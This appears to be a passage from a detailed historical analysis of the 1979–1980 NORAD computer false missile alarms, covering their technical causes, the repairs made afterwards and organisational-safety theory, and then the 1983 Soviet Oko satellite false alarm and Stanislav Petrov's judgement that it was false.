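| 0220 | 0000 **0010 0010** 0000 |
| 2020 | **0010** 0000 **0010** 0000 |

Changing one bit from 0 to 1 can turn the digit 0 into a 2. In the last digit, this changes a count of zero missiles to 2, and two places to the left it changes the count to 200. Changing two bits can produce 2,020. The same would happen in ASCII, a standard code for text, because its codes for 0 and 2 also differ by one bit.

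The pattern is strong evidence for this kind of fault. Of the 10,000 numbers from 0000 to 9999, only 16 consist entirely of 0s and 2s. The false displays showed seven different totals over the three days, and five of them (2, 200, 220, 2,000 and 2,020) are among those 16. Random digits would hardly ever have produced so many, although Borning wrote that the failed chip had inserted "random digits".

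A single wrong bit does not explain the other two totals, the six missiles at the NMCC on 6 June and the 9,000 at the ANMCC on 28 May. In the example's encoding, 6 is 0110, which requires a second wrong bit, and 9 is 1001, which requires two wrong bits, neither of them the bit worth 2. A 74175 holds four bits at once, so a chip that failed in several ways could in principle have produced either digit. Alternatively, a display may have added up several parts of the message, since three 2s make 6. Reaching 9,000 this way would take at least five entries, for example four of 2,200 and one of 200. In one memorandum to Carter, Brown reported both totals and attributed all the false displays to random 2s, without commenting on the mismatch.

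### Why nothing caught the error

The faulty chip could raise a nuclear alarm only because nothing checked the message between the chip and the displays. Borning found that NORAD had used none of the standard methods of detecting or correcting errors in these messages. GAO also attributed the false alarm to insufficient software checks of outgoing warnings.

A parity bit is the simplest such method. The sender adds one bit to each digit to make the total number of 1s even. It sends a zero as 0000 with a parity bit of 0. If a fault changes the digit to 0010, the receiver counts an odd number of 1s and rejects the message. A single parity bit for the whole message would be weaker because two errors cancel out. The false 2,020 contains two extra 1s, so it would pass.

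Where the sender calculates the check also matters. If a multiplexer corrupts a zero and then calculates the parity bit, the bit matches the wrong digit and the receiver cannot detect the error. To catch a fault inside the multiplexer, the main computers would have had to calculate the check before passing on the data, or NORAD would have had to compare the outgoing message with the original.

NORAD could do neither, and its officers could not see the outgoing messages because their display received its data by the other route. When SAC asked about the SLBMs, they could truthfully answer that they had no indication of a launch, but they could not tell SAC that NORAD's own equipment was sending the false numbers. The filler made this worse because its format included space for missile numbers. If NORAD had used an ordinary test message without that space, as it did after the alarms, the same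 bad chip would have produced a garbled line check instead of a false report of an attack.

### A circuit that would not fail again

After 3 June, Carter asked whether the two computer systems were connected and what had triggered the false information. Brzezinski answered that the systems were connected, but that the connection did not seem to have made them behave the same way. Nobody yet knew what had triggered the false information.

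By 7 June Brown could identify the minicomputer involved. Budura's paper lists the clues investigators had by then: all three events had occurred in the same computer configuration, different posts had received different numbers at different times, and large totals such as 200, 2,000 and 2,020 had appeared suddenly. A task force of outside computer specialists reviewed the system at NORAD on 11 and 12 June, according to *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a Department of Defense progress report to Brown. The National Security Archive notes that the task force considered one integrated circuit the most likely cause but was not completely certain. Within days the Pentagon was telling reporters that a 46-cent chip had caused the alarms.

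In his next report to Carter, on 12 July, Brown wrote that NORAD "has been unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests". Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

The admission and Hart and Goldwater's statement that NORAD had reproduced the mistake on 6 June probably describe different tests, which would explain why they seem to conflict. On 6 June engineers ran the whole system as it had been three days earlier, and the fault returned. Brown was writing about later attempts to make the suspected circuit fail. Intermittent faults often appear in one test but not another, because they can depend on temperature, voltage or a poor contact that changes when a technician removes the part.

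Investigators examined a poor contact as one possible cause. They had found silver tarnish on the chip's pins, but four laboratories and companies, including the manufacturer, Texas Instruments, studied the tarnish and concluded that it had not caused the trouble. One of the four, Ford Aerospace, also concluded that the 74175 caused the June events.

The evidence against the multiplexer is therefore stronger than the evidence against the chip. The false numbers appeared only on lines that ran through the multiplexer, and never on NORAD's own display, which received its data by another route. The evidence against the chip is Ford Aerospace's analysis and the pattern of 2s, but tests did not reproduce the failure. Given the format of the filler and the missing checks, any part that changed a zero in the outgoing message could have had the same effect.

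### Why the procedures continued

If every post had decided within minutes that the data was false, it is hard to see why the NMCC raised the alarm to a higher level on 3 June. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer convened the threat assessment conference "as a way of terminating the incident" and to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This is possible, but a lower-level missile display conference could have done the same, and one did so on 6 June in about two minutes. The threat assessment conference was also poorly suited to calming the situation, because convening it automatically started measures to protect forces, and an aircraft took off in Hawaii as a result.

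Brown's account suggests a different motive. In it, the duty officer upgraded the conference and then asked for NORAD's assessment, as if he still lacked an authoritative answer. Budura wrote that NORAD had already called the data false, but an opinion given on a conference call may have carried less weight than a formal statement from the commander. Budura's times also suggest that NORAD switched off its high-speed output to the other posts for several minutes, until about the time of the upgrade. If false numbers returned when the line came back, they could have prompted the duty officer to upgrade the conference, although this connection doesn't appear in any of the three documents.

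SAC's standing instruction to alert the crews on any indication of an attack better explains why it started engines again on 6 June. Brown defended that rule. In the 1950s and 1960s SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. By 1980 it kept them on the ground and relied on warning to get them away in time, so it had to react to every indication, however unlikely. Starting engines is a minor measure, and a commander can reverse the order at once. Hart and Goldwater agreed, calling the response a "prudent step".

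The argument is weaker for 6 June than for 3 June. By then everyone knew that the system was producing false numbers, and NORAD was trying to make it produce more. The command posts had kept a secure voice line open since the first alarm so that officers could override false displays immediately. The display also showed BMEWS reporting ICBMs rather than SLBMs. A radar warning of ICBMs would have left about 15 minutes before impact, and SAC's direct satellite feed should have shown the launches well before the radar detected the missiles. SAC's controller had more time and better means to check than on 3 June, but the klaxon again sounded after two minutes.

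Officers still had a reason not to dismiss the second alarm in advance. Brown told Carter that he did not want repeated false alarms to cause officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack if stray data had preceded it. An enemy who could insert such data might hope that officers would spend the first minutes of the attack looking for a bad component. A fixed rule to start engines protects the bombers against this because it applies whether or not officers trust the computer.

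But that reasoning does not explain why SAC kept the alert going for 13 minutes after the conference had ended on 6 June. The most likely cause is the rule, because false missiles continued to appear until minute 14 and each new display was another "indication", whatever NORAD had said about the earlier ones. Hart and Goldwater asked more generally whether checklists could cover every possible situation, and whether training taught controllers to balance the checklist well enough with their own judgement. SAC later changed the instruction so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

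## Did the repairs made after 1980 work?

The repairs addressed the specific faults behind the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, and the published accounts describe no later bomber alert from either cause. But false events continued at NORAD, and the Air Force took until 1998 to replace the computers where the faults arose.

The first repair, the software trap that NORAD's engineers installed after 3 June, failed within three days. In the Department of Defense memorandum of 7 June, Brown told Carter that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". NORAD then moved its warning traffic to a standby computer, the Mission Essential Backup Unit, while engineers and commanders worked on more lasting changes. The standby used completely different hardware and software. It sent every command post the same information, but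 NORAD's officers lost some of the displays they used to assess an attack in detail.

| Repair | Fault it answered | In place by |
|---|---|---|
| Off-site test facility | Test data on live screens | September 1980, in part |
| Cyclic redundancy check | Corrupted numbers in outgoing messages | October 1980 |
| New line-check format | Filler messages in the format of an attack warning | October 1980 |
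| Display of outgoing messages | NORAD's officers could not see what other posts received | October 1980 |
| Permanent voice circuits | Slow agreement between posts that data was false | June 1980 |
| New SAC rule | Crews went to their aircraft on a single false indication | June 1980 |

### Separating tests from the live system

The off-site test facility in Colorado Springs duplicated the functions of the 427M system and had no electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain. Programmers could develop software there and overload it on purpose without touching the live computers. After the November alarm, officials approved the facility in less than two months. Hart and Goldwater put the normal approval time at 12 to 18 months.

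In 1981 GAO reported that the facility cost $16 million. Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress in 1985 that the facility, the chip and the test procedures together cost over $16 million (*Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, 1985). Both figures can be right if nearly all the money was spent on the facility.

GAO reasoned that a false alarm like that of November 1979 should not recur, because nobody tested software on the live system any more. That holds for software tests at NORAD, but not for the two leaks of test data in March 1980, one of which began in a radar's computer in California and the other at a satellite ground station in Australia. Testing on a duplicate of NORAD's computers would have prevented neither. A test of the whole chain from sensor to command post has to use the real chain at some point, and avoiding a false alarm then depends on advance notice and on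 somebody setting the switches correctly.

### Checking what NORAD sent

The engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman helped NORAD design and verify a cyclic redundancy check for its messages. The sender treats the message as one long number, divides it by a fixed number and sends the remainder with the message. The receiver repeats the division. If the two remainders differ, the message has changed on the way and the receiver rejects it.

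Suppose, in ordinary arithmetic, that the fixed number is 7. A count of zero missiles leaves a remainder of 0, so NORAD sends "0000, remainder 0". If a fault changes the count to 2,020, the receiver divides by 7, gets a remainder of 4 instead of 0, and rejects the message. All seven false totals that appeared in May and June 1980 would have failed this test. But a false count of 2,002 would have passed, because it is 286 times 7. Designers make such undetected errors rare by using a longer divisor.

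Computers do the division in binary with a simplified subtraction, in which two matching bits give 0 and two different bits give 1. With the divisor 1011, the sender adds three zeros to the message to make room for a three-bit remainder. The digit 0, stored as 0000, has the remainder 000. If the chip changes 0000 to 0010, the receiver's division takes one step.

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Corrupted digit with three zeros added | 0010 000 |
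| Divisor lined up under the first 1 | 0010 110 |
| Result, with the remainder in the last three places | 0000 110 |

The receiver gets a remainder of 110 instead of 000, so it discards the message. With a 16-bit remainder, a common length in communications, only about one in 65,000 random corruptions goes undetected.

Like a parity bit, the check can catch a fault in the multiplexer only if a machine earlier in the chain calculates it. Hart and Goldwater described NORAD's version as part of "end-to-end" checking, which suggests that NORAD understood this. NORAD also added programs that traced each message through every stage of its preparation and confirmed that the output matched the input. Neither measure would have caught the simulated attack of November 1979, because the computers transmitted the simulated data correctly, and a check on transmission does not test whether the original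 data is true.

NORAD's remaining changes were simpler. It replaced the filler that kept the lines open with a standard communications test message, which had no space for a number of missiles. Officers at NORAD got a display of what the other posts were receiving and an alarm that went off whenever a line carried an active missile warning. According to GAO, NORAD's commander in chief also had to release all outgoing warning messages. This requirement might have helped in November 1979, because NORAD would have held the warning of simulated missiles while officers checked it against sensor data. A real warning from NORAD would also have to wait for approval, although SAC and the NMCC received satellite data directly without it.

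### Slowing the response

The permanent voice circuits, part of a special watch called "Voice Tell" in the fact sheet for Carter, had their first trial on 6 June. NORAD gave its formal verdict in three and a half minutes that day, compared with about 28 on 3 June. Some of the improvement probably came from experience, because everyone on the line had seen false numbers three days earlier. SAC's crews still left their barracks despite the open line, because SAC's old instruction was still in force.

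On 12 and 27 June 1980, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commanders not to raise their readiness or move forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat, according to the Pacific Command's history for that year. In *3/6 June False Indications*, Budura described a looser rule for SAC, which could act on either direct sensor data or a statement of confidence from NORAD. The version in Hart and Goldwater's report also allowed exceptions, which are still secret. A progress report to Brown describes a conference call on 13 June to make sure that every command understood the interim procedures, but the copy declassified in January 2025 omits what the commanders heard.

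An example with invented numbers shows the new rule's drawback. Suppose SAC has two independent sources of warning, each with a 1 in 100 chance of giving a false alarm on any given day and a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real attack.

| Rule | Chance of a false alert in a day | Chance of missing a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alert if either source reports an attack | About 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
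| Alert only if both sources report an attack | 1 in 10,000 | About 2 in 100 |

In June 1980 SAC moved from something like the first rule towards the second, which made it dependent on the satellites for warning of ICBMs. If the satellites failed or an enemy blinded them, a strict version of the second rule would have kept the bombers on the ground during a real attack, so there was good reason to allow exceptions. Commanders still differ in how they weigh false warnings against lost time. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, found that the American doctrine for sending warnings to forces and allies in a regional theatre accepts possible false warnings to gain time.

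### False events after the repairs

In 1981 GAO called the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 preventable. Bowsher testified in 1985 that NORAD had dealt with the deficiencies behind them, but that false events "have not stopped". He gave no number or examples in his public statement, and the committee heard GAO's fuller assessment in a closed session. The later events may have come from the sensors, as GAO had expected, or from new faults in the computers.

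Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading analyst of nuclear command, also found that warning failures continued after 1980. According to the National Security Archive, he added that they did not trigger alert measures. If Blair was right, the new alert rules worked better than the computer repairs, but this conclusion is provisional because of secrecy about later incidents.

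Bowsher also described a weakness in the comparison the new rules relied on. NORAD used the 427M system, while the other three command posts used different hardware and software, so the two systems could reach different assessments from the same sensor reports. The Air Force had recognised the problem in 1980, but about half of the differences remained in 1985. If an officer at SAC saw a mismatch between NORAD's warning and the direct data, it could therefore mean a false alarm, or only that the two programs had handled a real detection differently. Giving every post the same software would remove these mismatches, but then one programming error could mislead all four posts at once.

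NORAD had made progress against the opposite danger, a system that fails to give any warning. When commercial power failed at Cheyenne Mountain, the warning computers could be down for five or six minutes until the secondary supply came on. A president might have only about that long to decide how to respond to an attack. An uninterruptible supply was due in November 1985. NORAD had also built backup routes around 427M so that losing its communications segment would no longer stop all warnings, although the backups could do less.

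The underlying computers had hardly changed. In August 1981 the Joint Chiefs stopped requiring NORAD to use the Pentagon's standard machines, but NORAD was still using them in 1985. Parts were becoming obsolete. The software did not separate its functions cleanly, so any change was difficult, including fixing a fault.

### Replacing the computers

The Air Force began five separate programmes in 1981 to replace the equipment in Cheyenne Mountain. Its estimates for the work kept changing, as GAO's reports and Bowsher's testimony show.

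| Year of estimate | Expected completion | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 1987 | $968 million |
| 1985 | 1992 at the earliest | Not given |
| 1989 | December 1995 | $1.58 billion |
| 1994 | December 1998 | More than $1.86 billion |

In 1989 the Air Force combined the five programmes and a backup centre at Offutt into the Cheyenne Mountain Upgrade. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1991) found that the new budget left out about $182 million for testing, running and maintaining parts of the system before the whole was ready. Managers were also postponing requirements to later phases, which let them meet their immediate targets but hid how much work remained.

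By the time GAO published *Attack Warning* (1994), the Air Force had declared three of the new subsystems initially operational. Its own testers found that none of them met users' requirements. The new communications subsystem often took too long to relay critical warning messages and sometimes did not relay them at all. It could process three frames of data a second, but one computer needed to send it 30. The Air Force had to keep the old computers running beside the new ones, which cost an extra $22 million a year.

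The upgrade became operational in 1998, 11 years late and almost $1 billion over its original budget, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006). That year the Department of Defense concluded that some of the systems were poorly integrated and that manufacturers no longer made some of the components. It began another modernisation programme in 2000. By 2006 the programme's estimated cost through 2006 had risen from $467 million to $707 million, and it had no completion date. Lockheed Martin completed the programme's first block in 2008, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin upgrades communications processing in Cheyenne Mountain strategic command post* (2008).

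### Can such organisations learn from false alarms?

Scholars disagree about how safe an organisation like NORAD can become by correcting its mistakes. The pessimistic view draws on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident that nobody foresaw, however careful its operators are. A system is complex if its parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another so quickly or automatically that people have little chance to intervene. Perrow called accidents in such systems normal because they follow from the design.

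Sagan applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argued that an extra safeguard makes a system more complex and can itself create a new way for it to fail. He also doubted that organisations draw the right lessons, because their leaders want to protect their reputations and find it easier to blame a part or an operator than the design. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan saw the false warnings as symptoms of deeper faults in the command system, while defense officials blamed a 46-cent chip or a wrong tape and convinced themselves that the system was "foolproof".

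High-reliability theory grew out of research at Berkeley by Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others, who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. They found organisations that ran hazardous technology for years with remarkably few serious accidents. Leaders gave safety a high priority and paid for backup equipment. Staff trained constantly, the people closest to a problem had authority to act on it, and everyone treated small errors as information about larger ones. In "A Strawman Speaks Up" (1994), La Porte objected that Sagan had presented this work as a rival theory. He replied that the Berkeley group had described how such organisations operate and had never promised that these organisations could prevent every accident.

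Officials made a stronger claim. Brown accepted that computers would produce more false alerts, but in his talking points for Carter he expressed confidence that human safeguards would "catch all false-alerts no matter how they are generated". He also ruled out any irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater similarly argued that "the total system worked properly" in June 1980 because people correctly judged the false information from the machines.

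The senators' figures give this view some support, but they do not come close to justifying the word "all". In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 147 missile display conferences on detections that might have threatened North America, and none led to an irreversible step. Even if all 147 had been equally hard, this record would show only that the chance of a disastrous misjudgement was probably below about 2 per cent per conference, by the usual 95 per cent standard. Most were much easier than the alarm of 3 June, so they are weaker evidence about the hard cases.

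The line-check message is a useful test of these views. It was a reliability feature, and its format had a plausible advantage, since a message in the form of a real warning tested the same equipment that a real warning would need. The feature protected against a missed warning, but it also meant that a faulty chip could generate false reports of thousands of missiles. This is strong evidence for Sagan's point about safeguards.

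The 1980 failure is weaker evidence that such failures are inevitable. Perrow distinguished accidents caused by unexpected interactions from simpler ones that begin when a single component fails. In 1980 one component failed, and NORAD had left out error checks that were already standard. Competent reviewers could have found the problem in advance by asking what would happen if a zero in a message changed, so GAO had good grounds for calling the failure preventable.

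High-reliability theory better explains how the alarms ended. Separate sensor feeds contradicted the false messages, trained officers trusted the feeds, and NORAD changed the message format within months. The theory fits the period before the alarms less well. An organisation that learned from small errors would have kept records of false transmissions before June 1980, and would probably have switched to its backup computer while it investigated the six-second alarm of 28 May.

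With the new format, an ordinary test message still shows that a line is open, but no longer shows that a warning containing numbers would appear correctly at the other end. Unless NORAD tests real warning messages in some other way, a fault in the warning format could go unnoticed until an attack.

The replacement computers provided a second example of a precaution that could cause harm. When several sensors detect the same threat, each sends its own message. GAO reported in 1994 that in some circumstances two of the new subsystems might treat these messages as unwanted duplicates and discard all but one. A function that reduces clutter could have removed the confirmation that dual phenomenology depends on. Sagan's theory predicts faults of this kind, but the Air Force had identified this one while the upgrade was still in development, as a high-reliability theorist would hope.

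Sagan's charge that officials blamed parts and individuals is only partly fair. In 1985, *Defensive Watch* in Air & Space Forces Magazine still attributed the alarms to a cheap chip and a careless mistake, though it referred to a "test computer disk" instead of the tape. But the Pentagon also acknowledged "faulty message design" in 1980, and NORAD did far more than replace a chip. Brown's memorandum of 7 June suggests why outsiders saw less of this. He wanted officials to be "brutally honest internally" but to make the repairs with minimal publicity.

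Management changed more slowly than equipment. Hart and Goldwater found in 1980 that four Air Force commands shared responsibility for the warning system, and recommended that the defense secretary study how to put its resources under one commander. In 1989 GAO still found no single accountable manager below the Air Force chief of staff. The Air Force did not start organising the upgrade around whole missions, such as missile warning, until 1993, after years of building subsystems that did not work together.

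## Why did Soviet satellites report five missiles in September 1983, and why did Petrov doubt them?

The false alarm of 26 September 1983 came from the Soviet satellite system itself, whereas in the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers had rejected the false warnings because working satellites had detected no launches. Shortly after midnight, the computers at Serpukhov-15, the ground station for the Oko satellites, reported one missile launch in the United States and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that no attack was under way, and the popular version of the story credits him with preventing a nuclear war.

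Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very bad in September 1983, because on 1 September Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior figures in the military, the intelligence services and the Politburo feared a Western first strike that year.

### How Oko watched the missile fields

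Each Oko satellite followed a long elliptical path called a Molniya orbit, tilted about 63 degrees to the equator. In his history of the warning system, Podvig puts the low point at about 600 kilometres and the high point at about 39,700. A satellite moves slowest near the high point of such an orbit, so it spends most of each 12-hour circuit far above the northern hemisphere. Once a day, each satellite reached its high point over northern Europe, from where the American missile fields appeared near the edge of the Earth.

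This sideways view set a missile's plume against black space. It worked only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the point where the missile's motor burned out. At steeper angles the Earth was behind the plume, and the first Oko sensors could not detect a missile against that background.

The view also weakened unwanted sunlight, because light that reaches a satellite from the edge of the Earth passes through a long stretch of air. According to Forden and colleagues, the sensors probably worked at wavelengths that air absorbs, as the American ones did, so most reflected sunlight would not reach them. At the longer of the two likely wavelengths, the air would also hide a missile until it had climbed to 30 or 40 kilometres.

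American satellites of the Defense Support Program (DSP) solved the problem differently.

| | American DSP | Soviet Oko in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit | Geostationary, above the equator | Long ellipse, high over northern Europe when on watch |
| Area covered | The whole visible face of the Earth | The American ICBM fields |
| Usual background behind a plume | Ground, sea and cloud | Dark space |
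| Missiles covered | ICBMs and SLBMs | ICBMs only |
| Where most processing took place | On the satellite | On the ground |

The American satellites discarded so much of the background on board that they sent only about half of one per cent of their data to Earth, while the Soviet satellites sent nearly all of theirs. Forden and colleagues estimated from the transmission rates that a Soviet satellite viewed perhaps 15 to 20 square degrees, less than a tenth of the Earth's disc as seen from geostationary orbit.

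Poor sensors were only one reason for the Soviet choice. A geostationary satellite that looked straight down on the United States would have been below the horizon for any ground station in the Soviet Union. Early Oko satellites also lasted only about two years on average, and Podvig notes that launching them into geostationary orbit would have cost more than using a larger number in elliptical orbits.

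Each satellite could watch the missile fields for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage needed at least four. The full design had nine, in separate orbital planes, mainly so that several could observe the same area at once. The designers knew that sunlight, direct or reflected off clouds, could blind a satellite, but they did not expect it to blind all of them together.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, counts seven working satellites in September 1983, two short of the nine needed. That agrees with the launch records in his earlier history, in which one satellite failed to reach its working orbit in July and another stopped working in August. Seven satellites, each watching for six hours a day, gave 42 hours of coverage a day, or an average of 1.75 satellites on watch at any moment. Nine would have given an average of 2.25. At some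 hours only one satellite would have had a good view, but no published account establishes whether the alarm came at such a time.

Each satellite carried a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres across and an infrared sensor that detected missiles. Computers at Serpukhov-15 analysed the sensor's data automatically. Several smaller telescopes gave a wider view in infrared and visible light, which operators could watch on screens to look for a missile without relying on the computers' analysis.

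### How sunlight could imitate a launch

Forden and colleagues worked out the best-known explanation of the alarm in 2000, using the satellite's orbit and the position of the sun. In their account, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was on watch and just reaching the highest point of its orbit. Northern Europe, directly below, was in darkness, but it was still day in the United States. At the moment of the alarm, they wrote, a line drawn from the satellite to Malmstrom Air Force Base, a major ICBM base in Montana, and extended beyond it would have reached the sun.

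They suggested that scattered high clouds lay over Malmstrom. Ordinary clouds scatter sunlight in every direction, so only a little of it reaches any one satellite. But near the equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. Flat ice crystals, which tend to float level in high cloud, can produce this effect. A cloud that reflects sunlight into a cone 10 degrees wide looks more than a hundred times as bright from inside that cone as a cloud that spreads the same light over half the sky.

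High cloud also weakened the protection provided by water vapour, which absorbs infrared light. Most of the vapour is in the lower atmosphere, so light reflected from a high cloud is absorbed less. The designers had chosen a grazing view to suppress sunlight, but it put the satellite where it could receive a mirror-like reflection. As the sun and the satellite moved, different clouds would have lit up in turn, and the computer would have counted each flash as another launch.

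Readers can check part of this from the time of the alarm. Moscow was ten hours ahead of Montana that September, so the alarm came shortly after two in the afternoon at Malmstrom. The sun was then south-south-west of the base, and the shortest path from Montana to northern Europe runs north-north-east. The sun, the base and the satellite were therefore roughly aligned in compass direction.

The heights of the sun and the satellite match less closely than their compass directions. The sun stood about 40 degrees above the horizon in Montana. A level mirror there would have reflected sunlight upwards at the same angle, well above a satellite at 12 degrees or less. To reach the satellite, the light would have needed cloud surfaces tilted by about 14 degrees, or clouds farther north, where the sun was lower and the satellite higher. Either is possible, but the description of a straight line to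 the sun can be correct only for compass direction.

Some other details in the 2000 article are also approximate. It gives Oko nine satellites and an orbital high point of about 32,000 kilometres. The altitudes of the high and low points of a 12-hour orbit must add up to about 40,000 kilometres, which fits the figures in Podvig's later history but not those in the article. The article describes the cloud explanation as a guess.

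Soviet sources support the general explanation but not every part of it. According to Podvig, a Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting conditions. His source is a set of 1993 articles by Yuri Votintsev, the general who had commanded the missile-defence and warning forces. Podvig's earlier history also attributes the alarm to software that could not cope with reflections of the sun. The evidence that sunlight triggered the alarm is therefore good, but the choice of Cosmos 1382, the clouds over Malmstrom and the mirror effect come from the reconstruction.

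The Soviet finding also shifts some of the blame from the reflection to the software. Engineers cannot prevent every reflection, but they can write software that checks whether a bright spot moves like a missile, as the American ten-second comparison did. Forden and colleagues thought similar filtering was possible in principle for the Soviet satellites, but it is unknown whether Oko's software had it in 1983.

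### The night at Serpukhov-15

Nearly everything known about events in the control room comes from Petrov, who first described them publicly years later. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time improving Oko's software. But he also worked regular 12-hour shifts in the control room to stay familiar with how the system behaved.

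In an interview that the Sun Journal published in 2004, Petrov described a hall the size of a gymnasium, with 80 technicians and 40 officers on duty. He sat above them on a mezzanine. When the alarm sounded, they jumped up and looked at him, and he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get back to work. A red sign flashed "START", the Russian word for a launch, and another message announced a missile attack. He recalled that his legs felt like cotton.

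The computer first indicated a single launch. A few minutes later it had counted several, and the warning changed to a missile attack. Podvig explains that the system classified alarms by scale, such as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. In some later interviews, Petrov said the computer had given the alarm its highest reliability rating, but the 2004 interview does not include this detail. Such a rating would not have independently confirmed an attack, because the computer would have calculated it from the same misleading satellite data.

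The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. This made a real attack more likely because the warning came from the satellites themselves, unlike in the American alarms. But the operators watching the satellite images could see no missile.

Petrov held a telephone to his superiors in one hand and the intercom in the other. The instructions, which he had helped write, required him to report whether the attack was real. He estimated that the leaders in Moscow would have had about 12 minutes to get to their telephones, take in his report and decide what to do. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. He then had to wait about 15 minutes to find out whether missiles would land.

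### Petrov's reasons

Over the years Petrov gave several reasons for his judgement. The table shows how much he could have inferred from each in the first few minutes.

| Reason | Value in the first few minutes |
|---|---|
| Five missiles were too few for a first strike | High, if the United States would attack only on a large scale |
| An attack without any preceding crisis was unlikely | Moderate, because relations were already so bad |
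| The satellite system was new and had given false alarms | Moderate, because it made an error more likely but did not identify one |
| The operators could not see a missile in the images | Moderate, because the images came from the same satellites in the same sunlight |
| The radars had detected nothing | None, because the missiles would not yet have come within range |

The most consistently reported reason for Petrov's doubt is the small number of missiles. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds. A country that strikes first has to destroy the other side's missiles before they can leave the ground. Five missiles could not have done that to the Soviet arsenal, and launching them would have guaranteed retaliation.

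An example with invented numbers shows how strong this argument is. Suppose that the chance of an American attack on any night is 1 in 10,000, that 1 attack in 100 would begin with only a few missiles, and that the satellites falsely report a few missiles on 1 night in 1,000.

| What the officer knows | Real attacks in a million nights | False alarms in a million nights | Chance that the alarm is real |
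|---|---|---|---|
| There is an alarm | 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| The alarm shows only a few missiles | 1 | 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The count alone makes the alarm about 90 times less likely to be real. But this assumes that few attacks would start small, and Petrov could not be sure of that. American planners had been preparing options for limited nuclear strikes since the 1970s. A few missiles might also have been the start of a larger attack, aimed at radars or command posts. Missiles from Montana would have been a poor choice for this, because they would have given the Soviet Union up to half an hour of warning. Submarines could have fired from much closer, and Oko did not cover their missiles.

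Petrov also had good reason to distrust the equipment. The military had accepted Oko for service less than a year earlier, although it was not fully ready, according to Russia Matters. Of its first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven had worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 had been destroyed this way by the time engineers stopped fitting the charges in 1983. Podvig also records persistent software problems, which Petrov knew about first-hand.

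This record of failures mattered because it showed that the Soviet Union had put the system into service before engineers had found its faults. It did not prove that the alarm was false. Most of the failures had left the system unable to detect launches, rather than making it report launches that had not happened, and a satellite that often breaks down may still be right when it detects a launch.

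The absence of a missile in the images was better evidence, because the operators were looking at the sky over the missile fields without the computer's interpretation. Officers at SAC had made a similar check in 1980 when they compared NORAD's warnings with direct data. But the images were not fully independent of the warning. The main sensor and the smaller telescopes were on the same satellites, and glare strong enough to cause a false detection by the sensor might have hidden a missile's plume from the telescopes.

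The radar evidence is the hardest to fit into the story. Shipler (2022), retelling an interview that Petrov gave the *Washington Post* in 1999, lists two reasons to doubt the alarm, which were the small number of missiles and the lack of radar detections. In the same account, Petrov took about five minutes to decide. But Soviet radars could detect American ICBMs only when they were about 15 minutes from their targets, roughly halfway through their flight, so at minute five the radars would have detected nothing even in a real attack. *Physics Today* describes the sequence more carefully, noting that the radars would have detected the missiles minutes after the satellites did. The lack of radar detections could not have justified Petrov's decision when he made it, though it could have confirmed it later.

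### How the story changed

Petrov's accounts differ on how sure he was, as well as on the radars. In 1999 he put the odds of a false alarm at 50-50. In 2004 he said that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure. These statements are compatible, and in both he is far less certain than in some retellings. They also imply that he was much more worried than the invented numbers above would justify. An officer would reach even odds only if he thought that small attacks were about as likely as false alarms of the same size.

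Accounts of how Petrov acted on his judgement conflict more directly. Forden and colleagues wrote that he "took no action", and inferred from his story that headquarters had been calling him to ask for more information. In the 2004 interview, Petrov said that he telephoned his superiors and firmly reported a false alarm. Podvig, relying on the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* and an interview Hoffman recorded in 2006, also writes that Petrov reported to the command centre above his own. These accounts may describe the same conversation. Headquarters may have already received the alarm and telephoned Petrov, who reported a false alarm when he answered. He would then have taken "no action" in the sense that he did not confirm an attack.

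The differences between Petrov's accounts do not suggest that he invented the story. Votintsev described the alarm in print years before Petrov's best-known interviews. Some differences are also to be expected when a man describes a few frightening minutes 16 or more years later, through interpreters and to journalists with different questions. It is well established that Petrov judged the alarm false and gave the small number of missiles as a main reason. Because his accounts differ, the order of events within those minutes and the weight he gave each reason at the time are much less certain.

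### Did headquarters already know?

Podvig's account of the command structure makes it unlikely that the warning stopped with Petrov and that Soviet leaders would have learned of it only if he had passed it on, as is popularly believed. Serpukhov-15 was the command centre of one division of an early-warning army, whose other divisions ran the radars. Three more command centres were above it.

| Level | Command centre | Role |
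|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serpukhov-15 | Received and assessed the satellite data |
| 2 | Early-warning army | Assessed reports from satellites and radars |
| 3 | Air Defence Forces | Passed warnings to the General Staff |
| 4 | General Staff | Could contact the political leadership |

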